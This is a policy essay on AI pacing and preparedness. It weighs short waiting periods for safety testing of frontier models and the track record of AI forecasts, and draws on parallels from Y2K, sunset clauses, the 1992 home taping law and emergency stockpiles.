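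Sacks has a point about the cutoff. A testing regime that costs every company $20 million a year would hardly affect Anthropic, but it could ruin a start-up. His criticism applies less to the waiting period if the law follows Anthropic's version, which covers only models that advance the frontier, because the leader would have to wait while a small company catching up would not. Karpf's criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is harder to answer. He accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the company winning that race should help set its speed.

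### Is a short wait a reversible safeguard?

A waiting period costs less than its length suggests, because researchers continue to work with the previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets the work back by

delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
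| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The wait has more effect when each model speeds up research more, which is when regulators would most want to slow progress. If progress stalls, little is lost by waiting. These figures cover one generation of models, and a delay to one generation also delays the next. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a published forecasting model of AI progress to estimate the total delay. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing could gain a year or two. Häggström compares the effect of Anthropic's 14-day promise to a driver slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to only 85.

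Those estimates depend on the forecasting model, but the wait is clearly too short to build a new regulator or solve a difficult research problem. It could be long enough to test an AI model before it starts work on its successor. The value of the wait therefore depends on what testers can find in that time and whether the company has to act on their findings.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests how to make a wait enforceable. The company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, which proves exactly which version it has submitted, and could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults appear only when models work for a long time or in large groups. In an emergency the auditor could release a named version early, for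 example to stop a harmful model that was already causing damage.

A regulator can shorten or end a wait like this, and the companies lose only some weeks of faster research. Changing the wait is easier if an agency sets its length within limits and the law has an expiry date. The recombinant DNA guidelines were easy to loosen for a similar reason. A fixed 90 days in a statute could remain long after anyone could justify it. The proposal should also explain what evidence would shorten or lengthen the wait.

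If American companies wait and a foreign rival does not, they may lose their lead and never recover it. A four-month delay matters far more to a company that is three months ahead than to one that is two years ahead, so the case for waiting depends partly on forecasts of what rivals can do.

The auditors would also need reliable tests and a settled definition of a frontier model. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework and found these parts much less developed than the section on overriding state law. Most of what the system needed to work did not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

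## Does preparedness deliver? Forecasts, wasted effort, stuck rules and lapsed readiness

Building government capacity before anyone knows which rules AI will need makes sense only if forecasts are too poor to plan on and early work is worth its cost. With a reliable date, a government could work backwards from it. Officials also have to loosen safeguards that prove unnecessary and keep funding the necessary ones through years when nothing happens. There is evidence on these points from AI forecasts, the Year 2000 computer fault, temporary laws and disaster budgets, and much of it is less encouraging than supporters of preparedness would like.

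### How forecasters did on AI

In 2022 a research group held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the scores for the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups had thought the actual results on AI unlikely.

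| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance specialists gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so the superforecasters probably made one large mistake rather than four. Multiplying their probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of seeing all four results, but that calculation is valid only if the results were independent.

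They made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. A planner therefore can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that every technology will arrive earlier than forecast.

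Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how large they thought the long-term risks were, so a minister can't use these scores to decide whose warnings to believe.

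Later forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

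The heads of AI companies did better than most, though they have an obvious interest in sounding optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. A forecast can therefore be badly wrong about what a model can do and still roughly right about how quickly the rest of society changes, which is an important distinction for governments.

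### Dates that moved within months

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published enough of its estimates for outsiders to track the changes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Many readers took this as a firm prediction. The group later added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its median dates were somewhat later.

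Progress then seemed to fall behind the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. Meanwhile, their forecast dates were getting earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

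In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident because they had better methods and more evidence. Twelve weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised all the forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

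The main cause was METR's November assessment of Anthropic, from which the forecasters inferred that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model-based forecast.

Other forecasters moved their dates earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects it by 2030. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Several of the forecasters were reacting to the same METR report, so these revisions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent revisions would be.

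A ministry that drew up a five-year schedule from the August figures would have had to start again in November. This supports the first assumption, though not for the reason its defenders usually give. The forecasters changed their minds because someone took measurements inside a company, and governments can pay for more of that work without agreeing on a date.

### What prediction is still good for

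A government cannot prepare for everything at once, and deciding what to do first requires some view of the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single team can build two safeguards against an AI disaster, one after the other. The quick one takes a year and would prevent 30% of the damage, while the slow one takes three years and would prevent 60%. Both will be ready after four years, whichever the team builds first.

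- If the team starts with the quick safeguard, the country has 30% protection in years two, three and four.
- If it starts with the slow one, the country has no protection until the end of year three, then 60% in year four.

The quick safeguard should come first if the disaster is more likely to occur in year two or three than in year four. A planner who expects the disaster soon, or thinks it equally likely in any year, should therefore start with the quick safeguard. Only a planner confident that nothing will happen for three years has reason to start with the slow one. Planners need only very rough forecasts to make this choice.

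Trends can help planners even when predicted dates don't. Extending the recent trend in AI test scores would have produced forecasts at least as good as those of most individuals in the 2022 tournament. But it can be hard to know which trend to extend. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd admits that his early forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last.

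Politics is another reason to predict. Leicht argues in *Powerless Predictions* that AI policy advances mostly in short periods after a shock, such as the first serious misuse or the first visible wave of job losses. Advocates who start writing proposals after the shock will be too late. He thinks AI safety campaigners failed to foresee in 2023 and 2024 how quickly economic interests would turn governments such as France's against them. He wants each policy organisation to bet on one specific future and build its alliances and expertise around it. Organisations that bet wrongly would become irrelevant, but at least one would be ready for whichever future arrived.

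That advice is reasonable for a dozen independent think tanks, but a country has only one government, which has to prepare for several possibilities itself. A government agency that guessed wrong could not simply close and leave the work to a rival.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for spreading preparations across the possible arrival dates. He notes that even people famous for expecting AI soon give very wide ranges. Before the November revisions, Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance that AI matching top experts at nearly every mental task would arrive in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have ignored nearly two-thirds of the probability.

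Ord expects ministers to make two mistakes with a range like this. The first is to pick whichever date suits them, on the grounds that experts consider it possible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait for the experts to agree, which may not happen until the events are under way.

Ord recommends giving the early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. But he would also fund work that takes a decade to produce results, such as training specialists or founding a research field. His median estimate is 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years away.

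Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reaches a similar conclusion from much shorter timelines. He thinks AI that can take over AI research has slightly less than an even chance of arriving in 2027, and considers a plan bad if it fails either in that case or if the AI arrives later. RAND has turned the idea into a national strategy, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises as spending money now to keep options open. The strategy includes ways to check that countries obey a future agreement, and emergency plans.

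### The Year 2000 fault

For decades programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits. Many programs would therefore treat 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. A bank's software might calculate the length of a loan from 1998 to 2003 by subtracting 98 from 3, and get minus 95 years.

The Y2K problem is an unusual case because its date was certain, but nobody knew how many systems would fail or how badly. Programs that handled dates after 1999 failed early. In the mid-1990s the tills at a Michigan grocery crashed whenever a customer used a credit card that expired in 2000. The owners sued the supplier in 1997 and settled for $250,000.

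Organisations began with an inventory and ranked what they found. American federal agencies listed about 6,400 systems as critical to their work and decided whether to repair, replace, retire or leave each one alone. Repairing a system could mean changing every year to four digits, which was thorough but slow. A cheaper method was to make the program read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. That works until 2030, when somebody has to repair it again. Testing often took more than half of the effort, because one unrepaired program could pass bad dates to all the others.

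The research firm Gartner estimated that the world would spend between $300 billion and $600 billion. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent more than $8 billion.

Very little went wrong on the day. American intelligence lost data from some spy satellites for a few days, reportedly because of a faulty repair. The most harmful failure in Britain went unnoticed for months. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

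Countries that had done little to prepare for Y2K also had few problems. Italy set up a national committee only about a year before 1 January 2000. The US State Department was worried enough about Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova to offer non-essential embassy staff there a way home for the new year, but nothing serious happened in those countries either.

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in a 2005 article that by 1999 governments had enough information to scale back work on the Y2K bug and wait for most of the remaining systems to fail before fixing them. Schools and small businesses that had done nothing fared about as well as organisations that had spent heavily. Quiggin blamed the incentives of officials, who would lose their jobs if they ignored the bug and were unlucky, but would face no criticism for spending too much.

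Defenders of the repairs answer that late starters benefited from what others had already done. Microsoft, IBM and other suppliers had corrected their products for American and British customers, and everyone else could install the same corrections. Early tests had also shown that the chips inside lifts and pumps seldom depended on the year, so latecomers could skip them. Countries with fewer computers were also less exposed to failures.

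Waiting was also safer for some than it would have been for all, because firms whose systems fail at the same time compete for the same programmers. In a hypothetical country, 10,000 firms each have a fault that takes a programmer five working days to fix, and only 1,000 programmers can do it. If every firm waits for its system to fail, each programmer has ten firms to visit, and the last ones wait fifty working days. If 9,000 firms make the repair in advance, the programmers can fix the rest within a week, so a firm that did nothing would look wise only because most others had prepared.

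This answers Quiggin's comparison only in part. Italy and South Korea were not short of computers, and suppliers' corrections did not fix software that companies had written for themselves. Most American states also began their 2000 financial year on 1 July 1999 without their accounts failing, which was an early sign that the fears were too great. Repairing the systems used for payments, power grids and benefit offices was probably worth the money, but much of the late spending on minor systems probably was not.

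Some of the work had other uses. Many organisations replaced software that was due for replacement anyway, and financial firms in New York used their Year 2000 emergency plans after the September 2001 attacks. But companies could have got those benefits for less money without the deadline.

### Why success looks like a false alarm

When precautions avert a real danger, the result looks the same as if the danger had been imaginary, because nothing happens. People who see only the result will tend to conclude the money was wasted, and will be harder to persuade next time.

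How much anyone should learn from a quiet day depends on who had it. Suppose an observer initially thinks a danger is as likely to be real as not, and is certain that the day will be quiet if the danger isn't real. The figures in the middle column are again invented.

| Who had the quiet day | Chance of that if the danger was real | Chance the danger was real, given the quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| A country whose precautions work 95% of the time | 95% | 49% |
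| An unprepared country that others' repairs helped | 60% | 38% |
| An unprepared country that had no help | 10% | 9% |

If nothing goes wrong in an unprepared country that had no outside help, that is nearly conclusive evidence that preparation was unnecessary. The same outcome in a well-prepared country is almost worthless as evidence, because preparation may have prevented the harm. Quiggin treats Italy as close to the first case, while his critics say it was unprepared but had outside help. The 1976 swine flu programme is easier to judge, because most Americans were never vaccinated and the virus did not spread among them either.

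Officials can prepare for this argument by logging the faults that engineers find in testing, with an estimate of what each would have done. Where it is safe, they can also run a trial in which some systems go without the precaution. Either is more persuasive than the absence of a disaster. Few organisations kept a usable log in 1999, partly because their lawyers worried about what it might reveal in court.

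### Temporary laws that became permanent

Preparedness-based policy depends on governments removing safeguards they no longer need. The usual legal device is a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the law, whereas normally opponents would need one to repeal it.

Anti-terrorism powers can outlast their original expiry dates. Within days of the bombings that killed 21 people in Birmingham in November 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was to last six months. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it for more than 25 years, then replaced it with a permanent law. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended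 the other two, which lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on terms.

In 2010 the American political scientist John Finn examined sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws and found little sign that they reliably produced the careful review their supporters promise. Legislators face the same incentive as Quiggin's officials. Voters will blame them if they let a power lapse and an attack follows, but not if they renew a power unnecessarily.

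Emergency powers have a similar record. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than 45 years. In a 2021 study of 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. Some of the higher risk may be due to the wars and crises that led to the emergencies rather than the powers themselves.

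Some temporary laws do end. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, ministers dropped several of its powers early, and most of the rest expired on time. This was probably partly because the powers had inconvenienced nearly everybody and people could see the danger receding. Surveillance powers, by contrast, noticeably burden few people, and a year without attacks doesn't prove that the terrorist threat has passed.

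Texas has made sunset clauses work for ordinary agencies. Since 1977, most state agencies there have come up for abolition about every twelve years unless the legislature renews them. A permanent staff first reviews each agency and recommends what to do with it. The legislature has abolished about 40 outright. Dozens of other states copied the expiry date, but several gave it up because reviews took a lot of work and seldom closed an agency. The review staff seem to matter at least as much as the date. NIH's advisory committee did similar work reviewing the recombinant DNA rules, which had no expiry date.

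An AI safeguard might have the opposite problem and end too soon. A waiting period for new models would mainly burden a few very rich companies, which would lobby against it from the start. Officials might then drop it, particularly after a year in which nothing went wrong.

### The law on home taping

Rules can also stay in force after they stop having any effect. In the late 1980s, record companies feared digital tape, which let people make perfect copies of compact discs. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 settled the dispute. It required every digital audio recorder sold in the United States to contain a circuit that allowed copies of an original but not copies of copies. Manufacturers paid a royalty of 2% of the recorder's wholesale price, usually capped at $8, and 3% on blank discs and tapes. In return, record companies could not sue people for copying music at home for their own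 use.

The law covered machines designed or sold mainly for recording music, which excluded personal computers. The exclusion seemed harmless in 1992, when a typical computer could hold only a few songs. By the end of the decade, people were compressing music into small files and sharing it online. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia started selling the Rio, a portable player that copied music files from a computer. The record industry sued under the law, but a federal appeals court ruled in June 1999 that it did not cover the Rio. The file-sharing service Napster started that month.

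Congress had let officials raise the $8 limit and approve a different copying circuit, but they couldn't change the definition of a recorder, which was the part that went out of date. The Act is still in force, but it does little harm because few people buy the machines it covers.

### Voters and preparedness

Preparation also has to last until it is needed, which can be longer than a politician's career. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether American voters reward spending on it by comparing federal disaster spending in each county with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for disaster relief, but not where it had paid for preparedness.

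A 2009 article estimates that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. But over the two decades the article covers, the government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and only about $200 million a year on preparedness.

The $15 figure is an average, strongly influenced by a few severe hurricane seasons. Counties that applied for preparedness money may also have been better run in other ways. In 2019 the National Institute of Building Sciences, using different methods, estimated that federal grants for disaster protection save $6 for each dollar spent. That is still a very good return on an investment that voters are ignoring.

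Uncertain timing further weakens governments' incentive to prepare. If a disaster has a 10% chance of occurring in any year, the chance of one during a four-year term is only about 34%, so about two in three governments that paid for preparations would leave office without using them.

In 2006, when bird flu was in the news and tax revenue was plentiful, California Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger started a programme that spent more than $200 million on a reserve of emergency medical supplies. The state bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals, about 50 million N95 masks and 2,400 ventilators. Maintaining the reserve cost about $5.8 million a year, less than 3% of the original price.

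Governor Jerry Brown took office in 2011 facing a deficit of about $26 billion, and California stopped paying to maintain its stockpile of medical supplies. It gave ventilators away without money to maintain them, and the masks expired. When Covid-19 arrived nine years later, the state was competing with other buyers for both. The upkeep for those nine years would have cost about $52 million. The cut was still understandable in 2011, when the state was also cutting schools and health care that people needed that year.

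A small levy on energy pays for Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, so its stockpile does not compete with schools for money in each year's budget. In March 2020 the agency opened its stores of protective equipment while most of Europe was running short. The levy did not prevent purchasing mistakes, and the agency's head resigned that April after it bought masks that were unfit for hospitals.

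Rotating the stock can reduce the cost further. If a government holds 50 million masks that last five years, and its hospitals use 10 million a year, the hospitals can draw the oldest masks from the reserve while new purchases replace them. The government then pays for storage and for buying the first 50 million early, but throws almost nothing away. This works for masks and gloves, which hospitals use every day, but not for a vaccine against a virus that nobody has caught yet.
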